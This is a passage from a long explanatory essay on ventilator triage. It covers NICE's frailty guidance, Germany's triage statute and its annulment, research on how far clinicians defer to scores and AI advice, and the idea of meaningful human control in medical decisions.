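Lawyers for disabled people threatened to ask the courts to review the guidance, objecting to the use of the score on people it did not fit. On 25 March NICE changed it, telling doctors not to use the scale for younger people, people with stable long-term disabilities such as cerebral palsy, or people with learning disabilities or autism. Doctors were to assess these patients individually instead. NICE kept the scale for older patients without such disabilities.

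No judge ruled on the case, so it proves little about what an English court would have done. But the challengers had an easier test to meet than Brose did. A claimant in England needs a sufficient interest in the matter rather than a certainly impending injury, and English courts sometimes review guidance that nobody is obliged to follow.

### Germany's triage law

In 2020 Germany had no triage statute, only recommendations from medical societies. A group of people with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this left them unprotected. Like Brose, they could not show that a hospital would ever turn them away. But the German constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, and the court held in December 2021 that this obliged the legislature to act.

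The *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, a paper by Germany's national council of disability organizations, describes the Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning. The court accepted that doctors could consider a patient's chance of surviving the current illness, but worried that they would lump disabilities together with other illnesses or habitually associate them with a poor recovery. It thought additional criteria could bring such disadvantages into triage decisions.

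Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The section allowed doctors to allocate intensive care only by each patient's current and short-term probability of survival, and barred them from considering disability, age or frailty (Library of Congress, *Germany*). Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. If they disagreed, a third specialist joined them and the majority decided, according to the law-teaching publisher Alpmann Schmidt (2026). Staff could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another.

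Under this law, two doctors would have gone to see both Ames and Boyd. They could have looked at the SOFA totals, but the totals would not have put either patient in a band. They might well have chosen Ames, whose heart and kidneys are in better condition. If Cole had arrived two days later, Ames would have kept the ventilator whatever the new scores were, whereas under New York's rules Ames could have lost it.

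Doctors' groups particularly disliked the ban on reallocation. It protects whoever gets a ventilator first, even if a later arrival is much more likely to live, so it has some of the same drawbacks as treating people in order of arrival. The ban appealed to disabled people because somebody who recovers slowly need not fear losing the ventilator at the next assessment.

### The annulment

Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, asked the constitutional court to strike down section 5c. The court did so in a decision dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November. Two of the eight judges dissented.

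The doctors had argued that the law violated their freedom of conscience. The court rejected this because they had described their work in intensive care in general terms, without identifying particular treatment decisions. The New York plaintiffs had lost for a similar reason. But the court accepted the doctors' other argument, and did not require them to wait for a shortage. The constitution protects the freedom to practise an occupation, which for a doctor includes choosing the appropriate treatment and how to carry it out. Section 5c restricted that freedom by regulating how doctors chose between patients.

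A restriction of this kind can be lawful only if the legislature has the power to impose it, and the court found that the federal parliament did not. Federal law can deal with fighting infectious disease. In the court's view, rules on who gets a scarce bed deal with the consequences of a pandemic, which the constitution leaves to the states. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the content of the law was acceptable. The judges did not reject protection for disabled patients, and the duty from 2021 still stands. The sentence that voided the law can be misread on this point because it names only the doctors' right (*Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025).

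The German and American courts considered similar documents, since neither the German recommendations nor the New York guidelines were legally binding. The German judges objected to this in 2021 because nothing obliged doctors to protect disabled patients. The American judges ruled in 2022 that disabled patients had no case because the guidelines bound no one. Germany later wrote a binding rule, and doctors were able to show that it restricted them.

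The German law left much more to clinicians' judgment than New York's guidelines would have. It required two doctors to examine the patients and estimate their chances, while New York's triage officer would have read a total off a form and looked up a colour. The German law still counted as a restriction on doctors, and New York's guidelines were held too loose to injure a patient, because only the German law was binding. Doctors had to obey section 5c from the day it took effect, but no hospital ever had to obey the guidelines. A triage officer with one ventilator left might have followed the New York chart just as closely, but the court was not deciding that question. Neither court ruled on whether a score may determine who gets a ventilator.

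### What the German states have done since

The annulment applies retroactively, as if section 5c had never existed. The law firm Heuking warned in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) that the ruling also affects doctors' risk of prosecution. The risk is greatest for a doctor who ends one patient's treatment to save another, because the German Ethics Council advised in March 2020 that this is not lawful if the first patient still needs the treatment. Section 5c had prohibited the practice outright, and without it doctors must rely on the general criminal law.

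Medical bodies still welcomed the ruling. The Ärztekammer Bremen did so in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025) on behalf of the city-state's doctors, two of whom had been among the complainants. An editorial in the Hessisches Ärzteblatt, *Besser spät als nie* (2025), argued that no law can regulate triage, because each decision needs a medical judgment of the individual case, guided by ethics and humanity. This goes well beyond the ruling, in which the judges said that the states could pass rules like section 5c if they met the requirements of the 2021 decision.

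Disability organizations feared that protection would now depend on where a patient lived, according to a press release from the Deutscher Behindertenrat, the disability council, *DBR* (2025). The federal and state commissioners for disabled people asked the states to agree on uniform rules at once, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025). Berlin's government also wanted the same rules in all 16 states, according to its answers to a Green legislator in Wahlen's *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025). In Bremen, the opposition Christian Democrats (CDU-Fraktion in der Bremischen Bürgerschaft) did not want to wait. They proposed a state bill and an interim rule that would preserve doctors' freedom to decide within clear legal limits, in *Menschenwürde garantieren* (2026).

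The disability council's paper of April 2026 makes the most detailed proposals. It would keep the ban on reallocation and require staff to record the facts and assumptions behind each decision. Nurses would take part, as would doctors who are not treating the patients. Each hospital would have a trained representative to watch for stereotypes about disabled patients. Doctors could consider frailty only where it directly affects the chance of surviving intensive care, and they could not use a standardized scale to assess it, which would rule out the kind of score NICE had recommended.

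The council demands that if intensive care offers several patients a real chance of survival, doctors must not compare how large those chances are. Ames's 5 and Boyd's 10 would then be irrelevant, as would a doctor's opinion that Ames was more likely to live. The rule would appeal to disabled people because, when doctors compare chances, a small, mistaken deduction for a disability can lose someone a bed. But more patients may die if the bed goes to the one with the smaller chance. The council does not say how the hospital should then choose. A lottery would fit its argument, and so would order of arrival, though the second would favour people who live near a hospital.

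At their conference in June 2026, the state health ministers agreed, with no votes against, that there must be a law to protect disabled people from discrimination and give doctors legal certainty. That law was still far off. According to the minutes, the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), the ministers commissioned a legal opinion on what the law must contain and whether the states' options are compatible with constitutional rights. They also asked whether federal legislation is needed after all. The court had left one federal route open, through the law on contracts between doctors and patients, but the federal legislature had expressly declined to use it for section 5c.

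Until the states agree, a German hospital that runs out of ventilators will again have to rely on the medical societies' recommendations, a situation the court found inadequate in 2021.

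## How far clinicians defer to scores

The American appeal court held that New York's guidelines had injured nobody, because no hospital had to follow them. One could argue similarly that a patient's SOFA score cannot determine who gets a ventilator as long as a doctor is free to disregard it. Whether this is right depends on how often doctors disregard scores, and whether they do so when the scores are wrong.

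Reliance means letting a system's output affect a judgment, and it is often sensible. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician acts on bad output despite contrary evidence. For example, a triage officer might give the ventilator to a patient whose total is low only because a blood test is missing, even though a note in the same file records kidney failure. In an omission error, the clinician does nothing because the system gave no prompt, as when nobody checks on Boyd because his early-warning score is low.

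Clinicians can also dismiss good advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, or alert fatigue when it comes from too many false alarms.

### Agreement and deference

An override rate does not show whether clinicians reject the right suggestions. Suppose two triage officers, Quist and Reyes, use software that suggests a colour for each of 100 patients and is wrong about 10 of them. Quist rejects only the 10 wrong suggestions, while Reyes rejects 10 correct ones and accepts all 10 wrong ones. An audit that counted overrides would record 10% for both.

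High and low override rates are both hard to interpret. A 2006 review found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts in hospital ordering systems. They may have been careless, or they may have been sensibly ignoring warnings about trivial interactions. Similarly, a doctor who agrees with every SOFA ranking may have examined each patient and come to the same conclusion.

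Researchers can test whether advice changes clinicians' decisions by randomising who sees it and comparing the groups. They can also plant errors in the advice to see what clinicians do when following it would be a mistake. Getting enough errors to study usually means making the system wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, which may put participants on their guard. A third method is to ask for the clinician's own answer, show the advice, and then ask again. However, doctors who have already committed to an answer may be more inclined to stick to it than those who see the score first, as most doctors would in practice.

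When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the clinician moved by dividing the change in the answer by the distance between the first answer and the advice. A doctor who first prescribes norepinephrine at 0.10, sees advice to give 0.30, and settles on 0.15 has moved a quarter of the way (0.05 ÷ 0.20). When the answer is a choice, it is more useful to measure how often clinicians who were wrong adopt correct advice and how often clinicians who were right resist incorrect advice. Ideally, both rates would be 100%.

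### Wrong advice about diagnosis and treatment

Most of the experiments are about diagnosis, and none of those in this section made clinicians choose between patients. One of them used patients much like Ames and Boyd. Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) showed 457 American hospital clinicians the records of people with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge the cause. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Some then saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately skewed, for instance to predict heart failure whenever the patient was obese, and accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. The researchers also showed which part of the X-ray the model had used, which should have revealed the fault, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that these visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

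*Augmentation or erosion?*, a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, also from 2023, found a much larger drop. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with a suggested category beside each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was correct. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. The researchers made up the suggestions and told the radiologists that they came from a new AI product. So the study measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, and that advice was wrong more often than a hospital would probably accept.

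Training doctors to use AI does not seem to be enough to keep them from following its mistakes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Half of the physicians were offered error-free suggestions, and the other half were offered suggestions containing serious planted mistakes. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reported average scores of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second. The effect on those who consulted ChatGPT was probably larger, since the averages include physicians who never did.

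Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions, saw the answer of an assistant that cited its sources, and could then change their own. The researchers did not plant the assistant's mistakes. When the physician was wrong and the assistant was right, the physician switched 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up in about one case in three.

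Physicians who thought that none of the cited sources supported the assistant's wrong answer kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one source supported it. The samples are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

Deferring still improved the physicians' accuracy overall, from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the assistant corrected 110 wrong answers and only 23 right ones became wrong. The benefit depends on how good the advice is. Among the patients on life support around St. Louis, SOFA ranked the risk of death barely better than chance, so a doctor who deferred to it would have risked the same kind of mistake for little benefit.

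Doctors resisted bad advice best in an intensive care simulation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 intensive care physicians each treat six simulated patients with sepsis, in a room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the physician chose doses of fluid and of a drug to raise blood pressure, then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the dangerous doses if a machine were about to give them automatically, or 92% counting those for which they asked for a senior opinion. Only 5% of the nurse's scripted attempts to talk them out of it worked.

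The physicians had advantages that a triage officer might not have. They were under no time pressure, and they had examined the patient and chosen a dose first. The dangerous recommendations were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made them easier to catch. Other researchers have planted subtler errors. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians made decisions about time-critical emergencies, and the wrong recommendations were all for treatments that were already borderline.

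Even physicians who reject advice may be influenced by it. In the sepsis simulation, how far physicians moved their own doses towards the recommendation did not differ significantly between safe and dangerous advice. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they looked longer at dangerous recommendations but did not go back to the chart or monitor to work out what was wrong.

### Good advice that clinicians ignored

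The physicians in the sepsis simulation also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of these decisions may have been reasonable, since nobody knows the ideal dose for a particular patient with sepsis, but a clinician who catches most bad advice may also reject a lot of good advice.

In a 2021 Danish trial, Blomberg and colleagues used software to listen to emergency calls in Copenhagen and flag likely cardiac arrests. For each of the 5,242 flagged calls, they randomised whether the call-taker saw an alert. Call-takers who saw one recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Call-takers who saw alerts still missed 22 of the 318 confirmed arrests in their group. They had some reason to be sceptical, because only about one in eight flagged calls was a cardiac arrest.

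That software is now old, but doctors have also failed to make full use of more capable systems. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* cites a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without the help of a large language model. The help did not significantly improve their performance, although the model working alone did better than they did. Doctors can therefore show automation bias in some cases and dismiss good advice in others, and the same doctor can probably do both on different days. The average level of trust matters less than whether clinicians trust the system when it is right.

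### Evidence from triage

Little of this research concerns who gets treated first or at all, apart from some Dutch experiments on human control in simulated triage. The largest body of data comes from ordinary emergency triage. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) covers three emergency departments in one American health system that installed software between 2021 and 2023. The software predicts whether a patient will die, or need intensive care, emergency surgery or admission, and suggests a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse sees the suggestion and the reasons for it within seconds, and may choose a different level.

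| Level the nurse assigned | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The software was only advisory, yet the nurses sorted patients very differently once they had it. The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so some of the change could have another cause. The departments also saw about 9% more visits in the second period, but even if all the extra patients had been minor cases, the share at levels 4 and 5 would have reached only about 30%. Some authors work for Danaher or for Radiometer, which promotes the tool.

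The change may have been an improvement, since nurses using the usual American scale mostly err by overrating urgency. The figures do not show whether the nurses still judged each patient for themselves before agreeing with the software. The stakes were also lower than with ventilators, because a patient at level 4 goes to a faster stream for minor cases and still sees a clinician.

Washington State tested teams that would decide which patients get scarce care. *Functionality of Scarce Healthcare Resource Triage Teams During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Butler, Webster and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which 11 teams, each with at least two clinicians and an ethicist, sorted real patients from a Seattle hospital by their chance of survival. The teams saw each patient's age, serious chronic illnesses, reason for admission and how the illness was developing, but not the SOFA total. The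 state had dropped the score from its plan because of doubts about its accuracy and fairness, so the simulations show how teams sort patients without SOFA but not how far they would defer to it.

The teams took a median of 102 seconds per patient and correctly predicted whether the patient would leave hospital alive in 71% of cases. Judging by the study's other figures, a team that always guessed survival would have been right about 58% of the time. Teams agreed only moderately on which band a patient belonged in (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the first round of simulations, a third of the patients in the "under 25%" band survived. These results support the New York Task Force's worry that clinical judgment would vary from doctor to doctor. They also weaken the assumption that a human who overrides a score will usually improve on it.

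*Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* (Butler, Webster and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that had no score to defer to and started to develop a rough one during a 90-minute session. In a follow-up interview, one emergency physician said that the team had begun by swapping stories about elderly patients they had known. By the end they were reasoning more like "65-year-old, diabetic. They're a yellow", which the physician found "clearer, but also colder".

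### Time, habit and workload

Clinicians can follow a score almost instantly, but checking it takes time. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study from China, reports that triage nurses have 3 to 5 minutes to assess each patient, including taking the complaint, vital signs and history. Time spent working out why a score differs from their own judgement leaves less for the next patient. The physicians in the sepsis simulation had about seven minutes for each patient and could take longer.

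Growing used to a tool may affect clinicians as much as time pressure does. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and finds that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. It separates the immediate effect, when someone first sees the advice, from the habituation effect, the further change after many cases. The total effect is the sum of the two. Suppose a tool raises a nurse's accuracy by 6 points on the first day, but the nurse stops checking it and loses 4 of those points over the next three months. The total effect is 2 points, but a one-day trial would have measured a gain of 6.

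Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which is the difference in performance between people who lose the tool after long use and people who never had it. A hospital that counts on its doctors to catch a score's mistakes needs to know the size of this effect, because doctors who have not made the judgment unaided for a year may no longer be good at it. A triage officer would start a pandemic without the habit of relying on a score, but could have formed it after a month of sorting patients by colour.

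### Employer targets and missing authority

A clinician can follow a score without believing it, because an employer may penalise departures or the rules may not allow them. Such compliance is not automation bias, and vignette experiments cannot detect it because their participants answer to no employer and risk nothing by departing from the score.

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, an American insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. They allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care that the patients' doctors thought necessary, and that it set employees a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says that the program is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota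 dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

If there was such a target, the prediction was advisory in name only. If an employee thought a patient needed 30 days and the program predicted 17, the extra days would have counted against the employee's record. The families also allege that the program is wrong 90% of the time, but they base this on the share of appealed denials that the company or a judge reversed. They say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. With so few appeals, though, nearly all denials stood, including any that were wrong.

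Hospital triage can more openly remove a clinician's power to depart from a score, as New York's guidelines do for Boyd's own doctor. In Washington the teams could use their judgment, but only on the information they were given. An ethicist and nurse told Butler and colleagues that "somebody else has already decided for us what the relevant information is". Another participant said the team had struggled with the form at first but "very quickly fell into line".

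Dividing up the work can also make the decision seem to belong to someone else. One critical care physician in Washington was comfortable with the task because the team only estimated each patient's chances, and "the resource allocation happens in the next step". In New York, the next step is for a triage officer to look up a colour, and that officer could just as fairly say that the estimate came from someone else. Other participants wanted people to make the choice. An emergency physician objected to using a lottery as a tie-breaker, saying, "We need humans to make this decision because it's that important".

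### Liability

Doctors may also follow a score because they could be sued for ignoring it. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, researchers led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in an invented malpractice case (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one version, a radiologist had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. Of the jurors, 56.3% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, and 72.9% did when an AI had flagged the bleed.

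The radiologist had made the same mistake in both versions, but the record now contained a correct warning. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were also less likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had agreed that the scan was normal, so agreeing with the system gives a doctor some protection. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Radiology Business in *Medical malpractice and AI* that radiologists are under pressure to go along with AI, since anyone who wrongly overrules it may be held liable in court.

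Hospitals and lawyers can reduce the effect. Jurors judged the radiologist less severely when they learned how often the AI was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. In a 2026 follow-up with the same invented case, 53% found against a radiologist who had reviewed the scan twice, a lower share than for one who had reviewed it once. That suggests that a visible independent judgment protects a doctor, though a second reading takes some of the time the AI was meant to save. Legislators have also proposed bills to protect clinicians who override software.

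These were mock jurors reading about diagnosis, and no comparable experiment has tested a ventilator decision. The incentive to follow the score would probably be stronger there. Suppose the triage officer gives the last ventilator to Boyd, against the score, because his doctor says that he is improving. If Ames dies, Ames's family has a document showing that the hospital's rule would have given Ames the ventilator. If the officer follows the score and Boyd dies, Boyd's family has no such document. A doctor who has followed the official plan can also more easily claim legal protection during a declared crisis. New York's reviewers would check afterwards whether staff had applied the rules correctly, so an officer who correctly applied them to a misleading total would pass.

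### How often an advisory score settles the outcome

The experiments give a rough range for how often clinicians with good evidence of their own follow bad advice. In the sepsis simulation, physicians let 17% of the dangerous doses through, or 8% if a request for senior help counts as catching the error. The dermatology physicians abandoned 35% of their correct answers when the assistant was wrong. In the mammography study, wrong suggestions reduced correct ratings by about 45% among very experienced radiologists and about 75% among inexperienced ones. The tasks differ too much to average the results, but the order makes sense because the lowest figure comes from doctors who had plenty of time, a patient to examine and an obvious error to find.

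None of these figures covers cases in which the clinician has no firm opinion. If Boyd and Ames look equally ill but have totals of 10 and 5, a doctor who is free to choose either will very likely choose Ames because of the score, without being biased. Advisory scores are meant to help in this way, but it becomes a problem if the 5-point difference comes from an old kidney condition and a drug that somebody started early, and the doctor has no way of knowing.

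A triage officer who sees only total scores would follow them nearly every time, even with full legal power to depart from them, because the officer would have no evidence for doing so. The Washington teams, who had a page of clinical facts and no score, often disagreed with one another. The German law requiring two doctors to examine each patient would have given the doctors both the facts and the power to use them.

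## What meaningful human control requires

German law would have sent two doctors to examine Boyd and let them act on what they found. They would have had more control than a triage officer with two totals and a colour chart, but it is harder to say how much control is enough. Writers usually call a sufficient level "meaningful human control", which means enough control for an outcome to reflect human reasons and for a human to answer for it.

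### From weapons to hospitals

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) reviews the objections to these weapons. Critics feared that they would fail to tell soldiers from civilians, and that nobody would be responsible when they killed the wrong people. Some critics, including the Holy See, held that a machine should never control whether a person lives or dies, however well it works. Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed that humans should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them.

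By November 2015 nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2018 the European Parliament passed a resolution in favour of banning weapons without meaningful human control (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023, *Outgrowing the infancy?*). The phrase "meaningful human control" was probably easier to agree on because nobody had said exactly what it required.

One disagreement was about when a human must decide. Roorda thought that commanders keep meaningful control if they follow NATO's procedures for planning an attack and choosing the weapon. O'Connell and Asaro argued that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The same disagreement arises in triage, where a committee can plan how to ration ventilators years ahead or a clinician can decide about each patient at the time.

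Health researchers took up the term "meaningful human control" (MHC) as hospitals adopted software for diagnosis and treatment. Hille and colleagues found in a review of this work that some authors used the concept superficially and only a few had thought through a specific use. They warn of "MHC-washing", in which people attach the label to a product without changing anything else about it.

### Tracking and tracing

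Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted an account of meaningful human control precise enough for engineers to use as a design requirement. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if their decision-making can respond to reasons and is their own, which it would not be if somebody had drugged or brainwashed them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to actions people perform through machines, and called their two conditions tracking and tracing.

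Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons and the facts that are relevant in the circumstances. One way to check is to change a relevant fact and see whether the outcome could change with it. If Boyd had a normal blood pressure without drugs, his total would be 7 and he would be in the red band with Ames, so New York's protocol responds to his blood pressure. It does not respond to how long his creatinine has been 2.6. His outlook would be worse if it had doubled since yesterday than if it had been at that level for years, but his total would be 10 either way.

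Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) illustrates this with the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Uber could not have met the tracing condition by arbitrarily naming the safety driver or a software engineer as the responsible person. The responsible person needs training for the role, and the system has to let them act on their responsibility.

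Both conditions apply to the whole system, which in this account means the arrangement of people, rules, institutions and machines. New York's protocol is a system in this sense, so it could be outside meaningful human control even if staff run it entirely on paper.

Having a human in the loop is a much weaker requirement than meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of an operator whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The operator makes a causal difference but has no information for judging whether to push. Other people in the loop have the information but too little time to use it, or can influence only a minor part of the process. A triage officer who must read a colour off a chart is in the loop, but no reason the officer might have would change the result. As far as tracking is concerned, the hospital could replace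 the officer with the locked cabinet that opens for the patient with the lower total.

A system can also meet the conditions with nobody in the loop at the moment of action. A designer who understood the system and accepted responsibility for it could satisfy tracing, and a well-designed system could respond to every relevant reason without human input. The main question about control in advance is whether any triage rule could do that.

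Kozlovski points out that tracking assumes a system can weigh the relevant reasons and act on the result, but sometimes the reasons do not favour one option. Thoughtful people would disagree, for instance, about whether Ames should still go ahead of Boyd despite severe heart failure. A protocol that always produces an answer can hide this. New York's lottery among red patients handles the cases it covers better, because the Task Force had a reason for leaving those choices to chance.

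### Whose control it should be

If a system makes recommendations to doctors, control might mean that doctors have the authority to decide when to defer to it. Braun and colleagues included this authority in their 2021 account of control in medicine, along with a human who is legally accountable and a say for patients over the use of their data. Doctors without this authority have to justify to patients a decision they could not have changed. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) accept that this authority is important but object that the account offers no way to tell whether doctors have it when they use a particular system. Boyd's doctor plainly does not have it under New York's rules. It is harder to say whether doctors have it if they may depart from a score but could be sued for doing so.

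Hille and colleagues add patients, relatives and other medical staff to the people whose values count. According to Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's summary of their review, they argue that patients should themselves hold meaningful control, alongside designers and clinicians. Patients bear the consequences, and modern medicine already expects doctors to make decisions with them.

Giving patients control is easier in one patient's treatment than in triage. Boyd can refuse a ventilator, but he cannot control whether he gets it ahead of Ames, because Ames would have an equal claim to the same control. Both can have a way to correct the facts about themselves and, through patients' organisations, a share in writing the rule beforehand and checking its results afterwards. Hille and colleagues propose that control has to be enabled, enacted and evaluated. Patients can take part in enabling and evaluating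 it even when they cannot take part in the choice itself.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's paper is about correcting the facts. They argue that a system cannot respond to reasons that never reach it, and that patients' and clinicians' reasons often don't reach it because other people or the system give too little weight to what they say. Philosophers use the term "epistemic injustice" for unfairly discounting what another person knows.

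NarxCare, an American system, gives patients a score for their risk of misusing opioids. According to research, the score may draw on a criminal record, a history of sexual assault, or how far the patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy, though the makers have not fully disclosed how it works. People in rural areas travel further for ordinary reasons. In one study, 20% of the patients flagged for apparently shopping around for prescriptions had cancer. A hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis because of a high score without letting her explain. Her record turned out to include medicine prescribed for her pet. Doctors may overrule the score, but those who prescribe against a high one risk legal liability and even their licence, so their knowledge goes unused, as the patient's does.

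Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe how this can get worse over time. Clinicians may come to treat patients only as a source of data such as scans and blood tests. Patients whom doctors have repeatedly disbelieved may lose confidence in what they know, and others may decide that speaking is pointless. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio have some evidence for the effect on clinicians, since clinicians in interviews admitted refusing prescriptions or cutting off conversation because of a score. They infer the effects on patients from studies of other settings, and nobody seems to have measured them among people with NarxCare scores.

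Triage protocols can exclude patients' knowledge more completely than NarxCare does. Doctors using NarxCare can at least listen to an opioid patient and take the risk of prescribing. When New York's triage officer assigns a colour, nobody has a formal chance to say that Boyd has had kidney problems for years.

In *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, Salloch and Eriksen (2024) object that people who demand a human in the loop rarely say what kind of thinking that human should do. They propose practical judgment, an idea they take from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. Guidelines often tell doctors to weigh principles against one another, but no scale exists for doing so, and obtaining consent well does not make up for treating a patient poorly. Someone with good judgment looks for an action that satisfies all the principles together, using each one to work out what the others require in this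 case.

Salloch and Eriksen want patients to take part in this reasoning by asking questions. People tend to think more carefully when they know they will have to give reasons but not which ones, so a doctor who expects questions may be less likely to accept a score without checking it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from studies of accountability in general. Boyd would also find it hard to ask questions while struggling to breathe through a mask, and in New York the officer never meets him or his family. His family can question his own doctor, but that doctor did not make the decision.

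Their method works less well when two patients need the same ventilator. Principles such as saving lives and treating disabled people fairly can together guide a good choice, but no choice will save both patients. Salloch and Eriksen concede that some real decisions involve a loss that nobody can reason away. They recommend that bodies that include patients, staff and managers debate such trade-offs, but add that these bodies "cannot fully preempt the need for judgment in concrete cases".

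### Two Dutch experiments

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to measure human control in two experiments that simulated pandemic triage. Participants played a doctor who sent each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. Patients arrived quickly and got sicker while they waited, and there were too few beds. Each participant sorted 16 patients alone and then 16 more under each of three arrangements with software.

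In the advice design, the software recommended a place for each patient and the participant decided. In the shared design, the software sorted some patients and left others to the participant, who could also take patients back from the software. In the pre-set design, the software sorted everyone using values the participant had given in a questionnaire, and the participant could only watch.

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tested seven health professionals, who thought aloud as they worked and gave interviews afterwards. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 people with no medical background. They measured control by how much of it participants felt, by how often decisions followed the triage guidelines in the judgment of an experienced ambulance nurse, and by whether decisions matched each participant's stated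 values.

| Design | Seven professionals | 21 lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Felt in control and responsible for patients | Followed the guidelines more often than when alone |
| Shared | Felt some control, but found it hard to keep track of all the patients | Followed the guidelines most often |
| Pre-set | Felt no control and little responsibility | Did no better than when alone, and felt less moral strain |

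None of the professionals felt that filling in the questionnaire had given them control, even those who noticed that the software was applying their answers. Six of the seven liked the pre-set design least, and the seventh favoured it only if people could overrule the software. One said of it, "I do not feel part of a team because I don't play a role ..."

The professionals' sense of control was a poor guide to how much control they had. They felt most in control in the advice design, but many changed their minds when the software disagreed with them, which may be a sign of automation bias. They thought its advice reflected what doctors generally decide, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten non-experts whom the researchers had asked to sort the same patients.

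The lay participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the designs, although only the pre-set design prevented them from intervening. The group was small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference. The measure of personal values did not work. Decisions were unrelated to participants' stated values, even when the software was applying them, and the researchers attributed this to their questionnaire.

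The results for the guidelines are more useful but flawed. Participants followed the guidelines in only 54% of decisions overall, partly because there were too few beds. The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing which beds were free. Some participants apparently sent a very sick but otherwise fit patient to the ward to save an intensive care bed for somebody sicker, which the nurse would have marked as a violation. The researchers could not tell how often this happened. Measuring control by adherence to the guidelines therefore counts justified departures as losses of control.

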